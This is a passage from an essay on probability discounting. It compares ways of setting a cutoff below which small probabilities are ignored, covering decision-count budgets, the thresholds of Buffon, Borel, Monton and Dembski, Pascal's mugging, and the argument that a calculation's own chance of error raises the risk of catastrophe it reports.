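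If the events are independent, the sum of their probabilities is close to the real chance that at least one of them happens. With a budget of 1%, that chance is about 0.995%. But the sum can be far too high when the events are closely related. Kosonen imagines an astronomical number of people who all face Pascal's mugger. The mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that anybody receives the reward stays tiny however many people he approaches. Under the formula, these people would use a much lower cutoff than they need.

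For an example, take a person who makes one decision in every waking minute, sixteen hours a day for 80 years:

N = 80 × 365.25 × 16 × 60 ≈ 28 million.

With a budget of 1%, the cutoff is 0.01 divided by 28 million, or about 3.6 × 10^-10 (1 in 2.8 billion). This seems reasonable at first. Pascal can ignore a mugger whose chance of being honest is 1 in 10 quadrillion, while an airline passenger still has reason to care whether the risk of a crash is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a million. The cutoff helps much less with the devil's offer, since somebody who values each year equally would still accept about 21,700 trades.

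The older cutoffs are too high for a life of this length. Under Buffon's cutoff, up to about 2,800 ignored events would be expected to happen, and the 1% budget would run out after 100 minutes. Under Condorcet's, the expected number is up to about 190. Under Monton's, it is at most 1.4 × 10^-8, or one event in every 71 million such lives.

These are upper limits, because they assume that every minute contains a possibility just below the cutoff. A supporter of Buffon could reply that few decisions involve a danger near 1 in 10,000. If a life contained only a thousand decisions with a danger worth thinking about, a budget of 1% would give a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, which is Daniel Bernoulli's figure. The same budget would give Monton's figure only if a person made nearly 12,000 decisions every waking second.

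### A ceiling is not a reason to ignore anything

Any cutoff below b/N also stays within the budget, and so does having no cutoff. The formula can therefore show that a cutoff is too high for a long life, but we need another reason to ignore the possibilities below it.

The obvious reason to ignore these events is that they will probably never happen. A person who uses the cutoff in the example has at least a 99% chance that none of the events they ignore will ever happen to them. If none does, they will have saved the money and effort of taking precautions and lost nothing by it. Buffon had no comparable argument, since he could only point out that people are not in fact afraid of such unlikely events.

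But a homeowner with a 1% chance of losing the house to fire could likewise argue that going without insurance will almost certainly save money. Most people would still call it unwise to turn down a fairly priced policy, because losing the house would be so bad. An argument based only on what will probably happen leaves out the size of the loss, which critics of probability discounting think should always count.

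Considering decisions as a series may even support expected utility. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider the larger series that a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. Like the long-run argument for expected utility, this argument is persuasive for probabilities well above 1/N and less so for the mugger's offer. Someone who took 28 million independent gambles, each with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of success, would have about a 3 in a billion chance of ever winning one.

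### One mile or a lifetime of driving

A dispute about seatbelts shows that the way a person groups their decisions matters a great deal. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who favor giving priority to the far future, argue that acting on a one-in-a-million chance is not fanatical. They point out that driving 500 miles carries roughly that risk of death, and that nobody thinks wearing a seatbelt is fanatical.

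An online essay, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, replies that a person can drive 500 miles by driving one mile 500 times. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the risk is 1 in 500 million for a single mile and 1 in 1 million for the whole journey. Someone with a cutoff between the two, say 1 in 100 million, would fasten their seat belt if they considered the journey as a whole, but would never fasten it if they decided about each mile separately. The essay's solution is to add up the risk over a lifetime of driving, which it puts at about 1 in 100.

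The essay gives no source for that figure, which does not fit the risk per mile. A driver would need to cover five million miles to reach it. Driving 10,000 miles a year for sixty years gives a risk of about 1 in 830. Both figures are far above even Buffon's cutoff, so the author's conclusion still follows.

A commenter asked about somebody who will travel only one mile by car in their life. The author accepted that wearing a seatbelt might be fanatical for this person, but not for somebody who will travel 500 miles. How far someone will travel in the future cannot plausibly affect whether they should wear a seatbelt today, because over any one mile the two people face the same danger and the belt takes the same effort to fasten.

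The same commenter asked which decisions to group together. Suppose a person will travel 250 miles by car and 250 by bicycle, and the risk from each is below the cutoff but the combined risk is above it. The commenter asked whether that person should wear both a seatbelt and a helmet or neither, and why, if driving and cycling are separate, main roads and side roads are not. If the decisions are grouped, the commenter added, the cutoff people use in practice will be far lower than the one they chose, because a life contains so many decisions. The author tentatively suggested grouping all the decisions that might kill you.

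A calculation supports the commenter. If Monton's cutoff applies to the total over 28 million decisions, a person can ignore a probability of only about 1.8 × 10^-23 in each one. The author agreed that grouping can lead people to reject changes in probability smaller than the cutoff, but denied that this makes the practical cutoff arbitrarily small. It is difficult to see how the two differ for somebody deciding what to do.

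A lower cutoff for each decision avoids most of this. If the cutoff is 1 in 2.8 billion, as in the example, a driver's risk of death exceeds it after about 300 yards. The driver should therefore take the danger into account on almost any trip, and doesn't need to ask how many other trips they will make or whether cycling counts as driving.

### What counts as one decision?

The number of decisions in a life depends on how we divide it up. These are the cutoffs that a budget of 1% gives for different ways of counting:

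| What is counted | Number of decisions | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One decision a day for 80 years | 29,220 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| One per waking minute | 28 million | 1 in 2.8 billion |
| One per waking second | 1.7 billion | 1 in 170 billion |
| One per waking minute, for 8 billion people | 2.2 × 10^17 | 1 in 2.2 × 10^19 |

For continuous dangers such as driving, counting decisions by the second instead of the minute doesn't change whether the driver should ignore the risk. A second of driving carries a sixtieth of the risk of a minute, and the cutoff is also a sixtieth as high. This is an advantage over a fixed cutoff, which a person can always get below by dividing a journey into short enough stretches.

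The probability of a single event stays the same whether we count decisions by the minute or by the second, but the cutoff changes. Suppose a donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing a disaster. Donors would ignore that chance if they made one decision a minute, but give it full weight if they made one a second. There is probably no correct count of the decisions a person makes in an hour, and even if there were, it would have no bearing on whether to donate.

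People also don't know how long they will live, so they cannot know N in advance. They could estimate the number of decisions they have left, but the cutoff would then rise as they got older. A 79-year-old who expects to live one more year and sets a budget of 1% for that year gets a cutoff of about 1 in 35 million, eighty times the cutoff for a whole life.

A cutoff that changes in this way may also lead to inconsistency. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of probability discounting, including one whose cutoff varies with the context, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

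### Who sets the budget?

The budget is itself a small probability that someone has to choose before the formula gives a result, so the cutoff is as arbitrary as the budget. Jakob Bernoulli's question about 99/100 and 999/1,000 applies to this choice too. A budget of 1% gives a cutoff of 1 in 2.8 billion, a budget of 0.1% gives 1 in 28 billion, and Buffon's 1 in 10,000 gives 1 in 280 billion.

The period a cutoff covers matters as much as the percentage. An allowance of 1% a year can add up to as much as 80% over a lifetime, even though it sounds cautious. Buffon faced the same difficulty in choosing a day as his period, although a lifetime is a more natural unit because each person has only one.

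I also doubt that anyone should have a single budget for every kind of event. I might accept a 1% chance that something I ignored will one day spoil a holiday, but not a 1% chance that it will kill my children. Setting a smaller budget for worse outcomes would make the cutoff depend on what is at stake, which probability discounting doesn't allow.

The argument for the formula also doesn't require giving each decision an equal share of the budget, because the budget limits only the total. Somebody could use half of it to ignore a 1 in 200 chance in one decision and divide the other half among the rest. Equal shares are simple, but a sensible person would ignore larger probabilities when less is at stake, which again makes the cutoff depend on the stakes.

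Keeping a running total of the ignored risks would remove the need to know N. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes something similar for offers like the devil's. The person ignores each small drop in the probability of the prize until the drops together reach the cutoff, and then counts them all. With a running total kept over a lifetime, a person would ignore small risks until the total reached 1% and ignore nothing after that. Whether they should ignore a given risk would then depend on how early in life it came.

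### How many possibilities does each decision ignore?

The derivation assumed that each decision ignores only one event, but any ordinary decision involves many improbable ones. A person stepping out of the house might meet a falling branch, a runaway lorry or an escaped tiger. If each decision ignores k possibilities, the chance that one of them ever happens is at most N × k × t, so the cutoff has to be

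t = b/(N × k).

With a thousand possibilities per decision, the figure in the example falls from 1 in 2.8 billion to 1 in 2.8 trillion. k also depends on how finely someone describes what might happen, since one lorry can be split into separate possibilities by colour and minute of arrival. Barrington discusses this kind of dependence as "partition sensitivity".

If a certain event is divided finely enough into possible outcomes, each outcome can fall below the cutoff, and the agent will ignore something that is sure to happen. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow rejected a fixed cutoff partly because the probabilities of many improbable outcomes can add up to 1. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, argue that a cutoff will either lead us to ignore risks we should not ignore, even someone's certain death, or be impossible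 for ordinary people with limited information to use. The formula seems open to both objections. The agent needs a rule for how broadly to describe events if they keep k small that way, and has to know k as well as N if they allow for every fine description.

A person can avoid counting possibilities by limiting the total probability they ignore in each decision to b/N, however many possibilities the decision contains. This sets how much probability they can ignore but not which possibilities, and ignoring different ones could lead to different actions.

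### One life or everybody's?

A cutoff that is safe for one person may not be safe for a population. If 8 billion people each live the life in the example and use Monton's cutoff, we should expect up to about 112 of the events they ignore to happen. If each event kills only the person who ignored it, 112 deaths over 80 years are very few compared with the deaths from other causes, but even one event would be too many if it could kill everybody.

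The same problem arises when people ignore small chances of doing good. In a case of Kosonen's, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has only a tiny chance of success, and firing it has a small disadvantage for its operator. Suppose that there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If they all fire, the Earth has a better than 99% chance of survival. But with Buffon's cutoff, each operator counts their own chance as zero and doesn't fire, so the asteroid almost certainly hits.

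Derek Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by the same standards. People who maximize expected utility avoid this one, since a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the world is worth far more than a small sacrifice. Kosonen argues that people who use a cutoff can avoid it only by considering whether the group's combined chance of making a difference is too large to ignore.

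If the operators divide a budget of 1% among all 100,000 systems, they get a cutoff of 1 in 10 million. Each system's chance of success is well above that, so every operator fires. If each chance had been below 1 in 10 million, nobody would have fired, but firing every system would have given the Earth less than a 1% chance. The formula therefore limits how much the group can lose when its members ignore small chances, provided that they all use the right N.

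A commenter on the seatbelt essay described a similar case without a shared disaster. Everyone on Earth can either accept a trivial inconvenience or run a 1 in a million risk of something agonizing. All 8 billion people have a cutoff just above 1 in a million, so they run the risk, and about 8,000 of them suffer. Yet they agree that 8,000 agonies are worse than 8 billion inconveniences. The essay's author was inclined to say that everyone had acted rationally and the 8,000 were unlucky, but had more sympathy for adding up the risks if each person's inconvenience would protect somebody else. The commenter found it very strange to treat a risk to oneself so differently from the same risk to another person. A safety regulator, or anyone else setting a common policy, would expect about 8,000 victims in both versions.

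If other people's decisions count, we have to specify whose. Kosonen considers two answers. One is to count everybody engaged in a common project. The other comes from evidential decision theory, which tells us to choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. On that theory, other people's decisions count to the extent that those people are similar enough to me for my choice to be evidence of theirs. The two answers can give very different values of N, and therefore different cutoffs. Which answer we use also affects whether a small donation to AI safety counts on its own or as part of what everyone spends.

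Leaving people out can bring the dilemma back. In another version of Kosonen's case, every planet has its own asteroid and a single defence system with a tiny chance of working. If the operators on each planet ignore the other planets, none of them fires and all the planets are lost, even though at least one would probably survive if they all fired.

Including everyone also has an odd result, because what the operator on Earth should do then depends on how many distant planets face the same choice. This violates separability, which implies that the better choice here should not depend on unrelated matters elsewhere. Most people would think it absurd for the operator to count inhabited planets before deciding whether to defend this one, and there is no realistic way to count them.

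The cutoff falls as the group of people whose decisions are counted grows. For everyone now alive, a budget of 1% gives a cutoff about 11,000 times lower than Monton's. If future people count as well and the human population stays at its present size for a million years, the cutoff falls to about 4 × 10^-24. In an infinite universe with infinitely many decision-makers, the formula gives a cutoff of zero, so nobody may ignore any nonzero probability.

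## Cutoffs taken from coin tosses and physical scale

Dividing a budget among decisions gives a cutoff that depends on how the decisions are counted. A cutoff can also be based on an event so improbable that it seems safe to say it will never happen. Monton chose a long run of tails. Borel asked how rare an event must be for nobody on Earth, or nobody observing the stars, to ever see it.

### Fifty tails in a row

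According to Kosonen, Monton treats at least 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as too improbable to matter, which puts his cutoff between 1 in 2^50 (about 1 in 1.13 quadrillion) and 1 in 2^51 (about 1 in 2.25 quadrillion). Monton's figure of 1 in 2 quadrillion is within this range.

This range fits the St. Petersburg game better than it fits the run itself. The chance of 50 tails in 50 tosses is 1 in 2^50, slightly above the cutoff, so someone who thinks of the run as one event should not ignore it. In the game, a run of at least 50 tails can lead to many different prizes. The most likely is the prize for a first heads on toss 51, with a chance of 1 in 2^51. Each prize's chance is therefore below the cutoff, although their combined chance is above it. A factor of two hardly matters at this size, but whether to ignore the outcomes still depends on how finely one divides them.

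Someone who tossed a fair coin once a second, day and night, would wait about 71 million years on average for 50 tails in a row, so it is natural to say that this person will never see it. If all 8 billion people on Earth tossed coins at the same rate, though, somebody would get 50 tails in a row after three or four days on average.

The example also gives no special reason to stop at 50. The average wait for 40 tails is about 70,000 years, still far longer than anyone lives, and a cutoff based on 40 tails would be about a thousand times higher than Monton's. Kosonen reports that Monton considers the cutoff subjective within reason, so Monton can offer 50 as his own choice without claiming that everyone must share it.

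There is also a puzzle about whether anyone can know that a long run will not happen. *Coin Trials*, an essay on the theory of knowledge, imagines a series of fair coins that somebody flips in order until one lands heads. Coin 1,000 gets flipped only if the first 999 all land tails, which is far less probable than any cutoff discussed so far. Suppose that the person knows beforehand that coin 1,000 will not be flipped:

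1. They then know that coin 999 will not land tails, since if it did, coin 1,000 would be next.
2. It seems that nobody can know that a fair coin will not land tails unless they know that it will not be flipped at all.
3. So they know that coin 999 will not be flipped.
4. The same reasoning applies to coin 998, and so on back to the start of the series.

They would end up knowing that the first coins will not be flipped, which is absurd when they are about to flip them. One could avoid this by denying that they knew about coin 1,000. Monton can accept this, because he only has to act as if the run will not happen. But he then needs a reason to act that way when a great deal is at stake. The improbability of the run is not enough, because the dispute is about whether improbability is a sufficient reason.

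### Events singled out in advance

Very improbable things happen all the time. Tossing a coin 51 times takes a few minutes and produces a sequence of heads and tails whose probability was 1 in 2^51, which is below Monton's cutoff. This isn't surprising, because nobody chose that sequence beforehand. If a friend had written it down before the first toss, you would suspect a trick.

Cournot's principle makes this distinction. Named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, it holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. The principle connects probabilities with what we observe. A fair coin could produce any series of tosses, so without some such principle no result could count against the claim that a coin is fair. With the principle, we can predict from this claim that the next 50 tosses will not all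 land tails. If they all do, we should stop believing that the coin is fair.

In *Probabilities and Life*, a book for general readers published in French in 1943, Borel stated his version, the "single law of chance", as "Phenomena with very small probabilities do not occur". The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, quotes this passage and summarizes what follows. Borel's clearest example was a typist who knows no German reproducing the complete works of Goethe by typing at random. He admitted that the law was imprecise because many cases fall between this one and ordinary unlikely events, so he tried to say which probabilities are negligible in which circumstances.

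### Borel's scales

Borel based his cutoff for the human scale on the risk of dying in traffic in Paris before the Second World War, which he put at 1 in a million. This must have been something like a daily risk, because Paris had nearly three million inhabitants, and a yearly risk of 1 in a million would mean only about three road deaths a year. Borel's argument is close to Buffon's, but it uses road accidents instead of sudden death and sets a cutoff a hundred times lower. It has the same weakness, because it includes no reason to use the daily risk rather than the yearly one.

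For the terrestrial scale, he divided this figure by a billion, roughly the population of the world, and got 10^-15. If each of a billion people faces an event of that probability, the chance that it happens to any of them is at most

10^9 × 10^-15 = 10^-6,

which is negligible on the human scale. This is the formula t = b/N again, with a budget of 1 in a million and one event per person.

A billion was a rough figure even in the 1940s, when the world had about 2.3 billion people. Using 2.3 billion would have given a cutoff of 1 in 2.3 quadrillion, very close to the one Monton reached with coins. Today's population gives 1 in 8 quadrillion. The calculation also assumes that each person faces the event only once. If a billion people each faced a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance every day for 80 years, the event would have about a 3% chance of happening to at least one of them, which is not negligible.

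The cosmic scale concerns the chance that physical laws, such as Newton's laws of motion, are wrong. Borel multiplied the number of observable stars, which he took to be 10^9, by the 10^20 observations that people could make of them. The product is 10^29, so we would expect an event with a probability of 10^-29 per observation to happen about once. For the chance of even one such event to be 1 in a million, its probability per observation would have to be 10^-35. Borel's cutoff was 10^-50, a quadrillion times smaller.

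So 10^-50 doesn't follow from the count. Borel only needed a number comfortably below 10^-29, and 10^-40 or 10^-60 would have served as well. The wide margin has turned out to be useful, since some modern estimates put the number of stars in the observable universe as high as 10^24. With 10^20 observations per star of the kind Borel had in mind, there would be 10^44 chances for an event of probability 10^-50 to happen, and the probability of it happening at least once would still be only 1 in a million. A text far shorter than all of Goethe is also improbable enough to fall below the cutoff. With 30 keys, the typist's chance of producing a given line of 34 characters is already less than 10^-50.

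Borel set an even lower cutoff for a container of oxygen and nitrogen. The gases could in principle separate by themselves, with all the nitrogen in the top half and all the oxygen in the bottom. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of this is 1 in 2^n for n molecules, and a litre of air contains more than 10^22 of them. Borel imagined a larger universe containing as many copies of ours as ours has atoms, repeated this enlargement a million times, and extended time in a similar way. Even then, the gases would almost certainly never separate.

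These figures apply to particular physical questions. The TalkOrigins Archive stresses this because creationist writers cite 10^-50 as a mathematical law showing that life could not have arisen by chance. Borel did not claim this, and he thought the probability of life's appearance was too complex to calculate. He also wrote that science and everyday life call for different degrees of certainty. He is therefore a poor authority for applying a single cutoff to every decision.

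### Dembski's bound

The lowest well-known figure of this type comes from William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher who defends intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of a designer. He multiplied the number of particles in the observable universe by the greatest number of times a particle can change state in a second, and then by a number of seconds:

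10^80 × 10^45 × 10^25 = 10^150.

His bound is one divided by this number, or 10^-150. The allowance for time is generous, since the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if every possible change of state of every particle since the universe began had been a separate attempt at an event with probability 10^-150, the event would have had less than a 1 in 20 million chance of happening.

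Dembski used the bound to infer design. According to WordDisk's *Borel's Law*, he argued that we cannot attribute an event less probable than the bound to chance alone, and he used this argument against random evolution. The usual reply is that evolution is not purely random, because natural selection also shapes it.

That dispute concerns how to explain something that has already happened. The same is true of the friend who wrote down the coin tosses in advance, where the successful prediction is evidence of a trick. Someone deciding whether to pay for a 10^-150 chance of a prize has no such event to explain. The bound implies only that they will almost certainly not win, which they already know from the probability itself.

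The table compares these figures as cutoffs. The last column shows roughly how many of the devil's trades someone who values each year equally would accept.

| Cutoff | Source of the figure | Value of the St. Petersburg game | Devil's trades accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | Borel, road deaths in Paris | $19 | 13,800 |
| 10^-15 | Borel, the same risk divided by world population | $49 | 34,500 |
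| 5 × 10^-16 | Monton, 50 tails in a row | $50 | 35,200 |
| 10^-50 | Borel, stars and observations, with a wide margin | $166 | 115,000 |
| 10^-150 | Dembski, particles, changes of state and seconds | $498 | 345,000 |

Even the lowest cutoffs exclude some gambles. In a dialogue that opens Kosonen's thesis, Satan offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years for a billion years. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. If it ever lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is 10 to the power 10^100. The chance of any heads is 1 in a googolplex, so the prize is worth a thousand happy planets in expectation, and Kosonen's Pascal accepts. Someone who used Dembski's bound of 10^-150 as a cutoff would refuse, but they would still pay Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of being honest is far above even 10^-50.

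### From "never observed" to "not worth counting"

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes the temptation to disregard a probability of around 10^-20 however weighty the consequences. Borel's counting helps to explain the temptation, because an event that unlikely will almost certainly never happen to anyone we know. But this doesn't settle whether the event should affect a decision. If an event has probability p on each of N occasions and would cause a loss of size L, Borel's argument shows that N × p is small. Because the argument doesn't involve L, it can't show whether the expected loss, p × L, is small compared with what we would give up to avoid the risk.

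Suppose that pressing a button gives you a dollar and has a 1 in 2.5 quadrillion chance of killing everyone on Earth. That chance is below both Monton's cutoff and Borel's terrestrial one, so under either cutoff you should press the button. But with 8 billion people alive and each life valued at $10 million, the expected loss is about $32. If everybody pressed the button once, humanity would gain $8 billion, but the risk of extinction would be about 1 in 310,000 and the expected loss would be about $256 billion.

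A supporter of the cutoff can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about chances this small, and that $32 is a strange price for something that almost certainly won't happen. That may be so, but a person who refuses to press gives up only a dollar, and the example doesn't rely on magic or on vast numbers of future people. To justify pressing, the supporter must explain why the number of deaths makes no difference, and a count of people or coin tosses doesn't provide a reason.

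The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to connect the two questions by appealing to the long run. Suppose you accepted a deal every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion deals, each with a 1 in 10^21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. The probability that none of them would pay off is 0.999999999998.

This counts against the long-run defence of expected utility, but it does not show that the gamble is worthless. Suppose instead that each deal gave you a dollar and had a 1 in 10^21 chance of destroying 10^100 happy lives that already exist. You could again make 1.9 billion deals and almost certainly never cause the disaster, but many people would think it wrong to make even one. They would object because of the size of the disaster, which does not depend on how many deals you make.

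Physical scale would support a cutoff better if it also limited how much anyone could lose. Suppose the worst possible outcome is the death of everyone now alive, a loss of $8 × 10^16 at $10 million a life. A one-dollar precaution is then not worth taking against any danger less probable than 1 in 80 quadrillion. This threshold is only one-fortieth of Monton's figure, which may partly explain why numbers of this size seem sensible. A larger population gives an event more chances to happen, but it also increases the number of people who could die.

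However, this is an ordinary use of expected utility, like the calculation about attention, and does not give a fixed cutoff. If the precaution costs a cent, the figure falls a hundredfold, and if future generations count, it may fall much further. The limit also does not apply to the mugger, who can promise more happy days than all the people on Earth will ever live.

### How close Bostrom's mugger comes

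In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers at about 1 in a quadrillion, which is twice Monton's cutoff and equal to Borel's terrestrial one. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will also use them to keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The deal depends on this second figure, which is a fifth of Monton's cutoff, so under that cutoff Pascal may ignore the offer.

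Together, the two figures imply that Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the mugger will keep his word if he does have magical powers. The mugger therefore only has to persuade Pascal that an Operator of the Seventh Dimension is more likely than not to be honest, without making his magic any more believable. The chance of payment would then rise above 1 in 2 quadrillion, Monton's cutoff would no longer exclude it, and the promised thousand quadrillion happy days would be worth more than 500 happy days in expectation. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, so he should then hand over the money.

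Under Buffon's cutoff, the mugger would have to become a trillion times more credible before his offer counted. That is a much safer margin, but people who used a cutoff that high would also ignore dangers they should guard against. Monton's cutoff allows those precautions and still excludes the mugger's offer, but only narrowly.

The mugger could also try promising less, since people may find a modest reward easier to believe. Hiller and Hasan have their Pascal suggest a formula for this, in which the chance that the mugger delivers x days of bliss is

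1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

This probability is about 1 in a billion for a promise of a single day. It stays above Monton's cutoff for promises of up to about 2 billion days of bliss, or more than five million years. But the expected reward is less than a millionth of a day however much the mugger promises, so Pascal would keep his wallet even without a cutoff. The cutoff would change his choice only if his doubts grew more slowly than the promises, as in Bostrom's version, where the probability is the same for every promise.

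Other muggers may not need magic. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it. That chance could still be below Monton's cutoff, but a listener can't dismiss it just by doubting that the Seventh Dimension exists.

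The closeness of these figures would be less worrying if people could estimate such probabilities accurately. With a fair coin, we can calculate that 1 in 2 quadrillion and 1 in 10 quadrillion differ by a little over two tosses. Pascal has nothing to calculate from, and he names his figures only because the mugger presses him for them. A reader of *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. The reader would have put a lot of effort into not moving if tiny probabilities had counted, and still thinks it sensible to ignore them because people are bad at assigning probabilities.

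## Cutoffs taken from the chance that one's own reasoning is wrong

If Pascal has no basis for calculating the chance that the mugger is honest, his figure of 1 in 10 quadrillion could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Some philosophers think this imprecision is the real reason to ignore such probabilities. A carpenter whose ruler is marked only in centimetres cannot tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide, and may treat the two widths as the same. In the same way, a person might treat a probability as zero if their evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from zero. The cutoff would then depend on how well people can estimate probabilities, rather than on how many decisions they make or how many stars there are.

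### Chances and credences

Hayley Clatterbuck develops this view in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from a research group that builds tools for charitable donors. "Rounding down" is her term for probability discounting. She distinguishes the objective chances that a model of the world implies from a person's credences, or degrees of confidence, about which model is true. At a well-run casino, the chance that the roulette wheel lands on red is 18 in 38, or about 47%. At an unfamiliar one, a gambler might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that it always lands on black. The gambler's credence in red is then

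0.5 × 0.4737 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.237.

Very small probabilities can also be of either kind. The chance of 50 tails in a row follows from the way fair coins work. But someone who gives the mugger a 1 in a billion chance of paying is expressing an impression, without a model on which one mugger in a billion is honest. They can imagine a few situations in which he is telling the truth and far more in which he is lying.

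Clatterbuck thinks rounding down is easier to defend for credences like this one. Someone who ignores a known chance throws away accurate information, and has to explain why the rules of rational choice should change at the cutoff. If the credence is vague, they can instead accept that maximizing expected utility is correct at every probability, but say that they can't follow the rule reliably when the probabilities are so uncertain. Suppose a mugger offers Pascal a billion dollars for his wallet, but a second mugger might offer two billion if he refuses. If Pascal gives the first offer a 1 in a billion chance of being genuine, he should hand over the wallet only if the chance of the second is below about 1 in 2 billion, and nobody could say whether it is.

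This defence doesn't cover the St. Petersburg game, where the player knows all the chances exactly, so it doesn't support Monton's cutoff of 50 tails. Clatterbuck leaves open whether anyone should round down chances that are known exactly.

### From coarse evidence to a cutoff

Clatterbuck does not propose a number, but one can be estimated from her example of weather forecasting. She suggests that forecasters may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%. If their margin of error is about one percentage point, they cannot distinguish a probability below 1% from zero, which gives a cutoff of about 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than Buffon's. This is far too coarse for many other subjects. An engineer may have excellent evidence that one valve fails once in a thousand uses and another once in a million, although the two probabilities differ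 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

For rare events, it is usually more natural to state the margin of error as a factor. If an estimate of 1 in a billion could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure lies between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100 million. That range does not include zero, and neither would the range around any smaller estimate. So a factor-of-ten margin gives no cutoff, while a margin of one percentage point gives an absurdly high one.

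Clatterbuck uses ranges that begin at zero, such as 0 to 1 in 900 million, and borrows from the philosopher Sarah Moss the idea that a person may act on any credence within their range. Rounding down to zero is then permissible because zero is in the range. Clatterbuck points out in a note that this may permit too much. On a deterministic model, many events have no chance of happening, so anyone who takes such a model seriously will often have zero in their range, even if the top of the range is high.

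She answers the charge that any threshold is arbitrary by arguing that the quality of the evidence limits where the threshold can lie. But somebody still has to decide how much uncertainty is enough to round a probability down. She asks whether a person who is 75% confident that the chance of a second mugger is above 1 in 2 billion may round it down, but doesn't answer. She says the arbitrariness has been "pushed back" and counts this as some progress. It is progress, but the required level of confidence also needs a justification, as the ignored-risk budget did.

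She also takes the stakes into account, which seems sensible but again makes the cutoff depend on them. In her version of the asteroid case, the evidence only shows that a missile's chance of success is somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. Rounding down to 0 means not buying the missile, which seems reckless to her. An estimate that is too low could get everyone killed, while one that is too high only wastes money, so she recommends acting on a higher figure from the range. She finds rounding down more acceptable when there are comparable dangers on both sides, for instance if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

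### When a calculation may be wrong

An unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what this means for scientific reports that put a very low probability on a catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report can only give the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters is

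P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10^-9, or 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, and we give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, we still think the catastrophe very unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6.

The risk is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been 10^-15, the risk would have been less than 0.1% lower. So once the chance of a flaw is much larger than the reported probability, lowering the reported probability further barely changes the risk.

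What makes a large difference is the risk if the argument is wrong, which is also the hardest part to estimate. With the same report and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are roughly as follows:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The possibility of error lowers the estimate only if the catastrophe is even less likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and then by at most one part in a thousand. It can raise the estimate by a factor of 100,000 or more. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about the argument lowers very high estimates. For very small ones, doubt is usually a reason to worry more, so it can't by itself justify rounding them to zero.

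Ord and colleagues' figure of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw is probably too low. They cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when they give a drug. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take reports at face value, the risk in the example is about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

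Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis estimated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce a form of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same form. The analysis needed about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

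The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The safety case had used the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore reach a reassuring conclusion that turns out to be right, but nobody could have known that before correcting the argument.

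Physicists have quoted much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat dangerous experiments, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40. Even if the argument for such a figure had only a 1 in a million chance of being flawed, the figure would be roughly right only if the risk, supposing the argument was flawed, were about 10^-34 or less. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about what would happen if their own physics were wrong.

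### Which number does this give?

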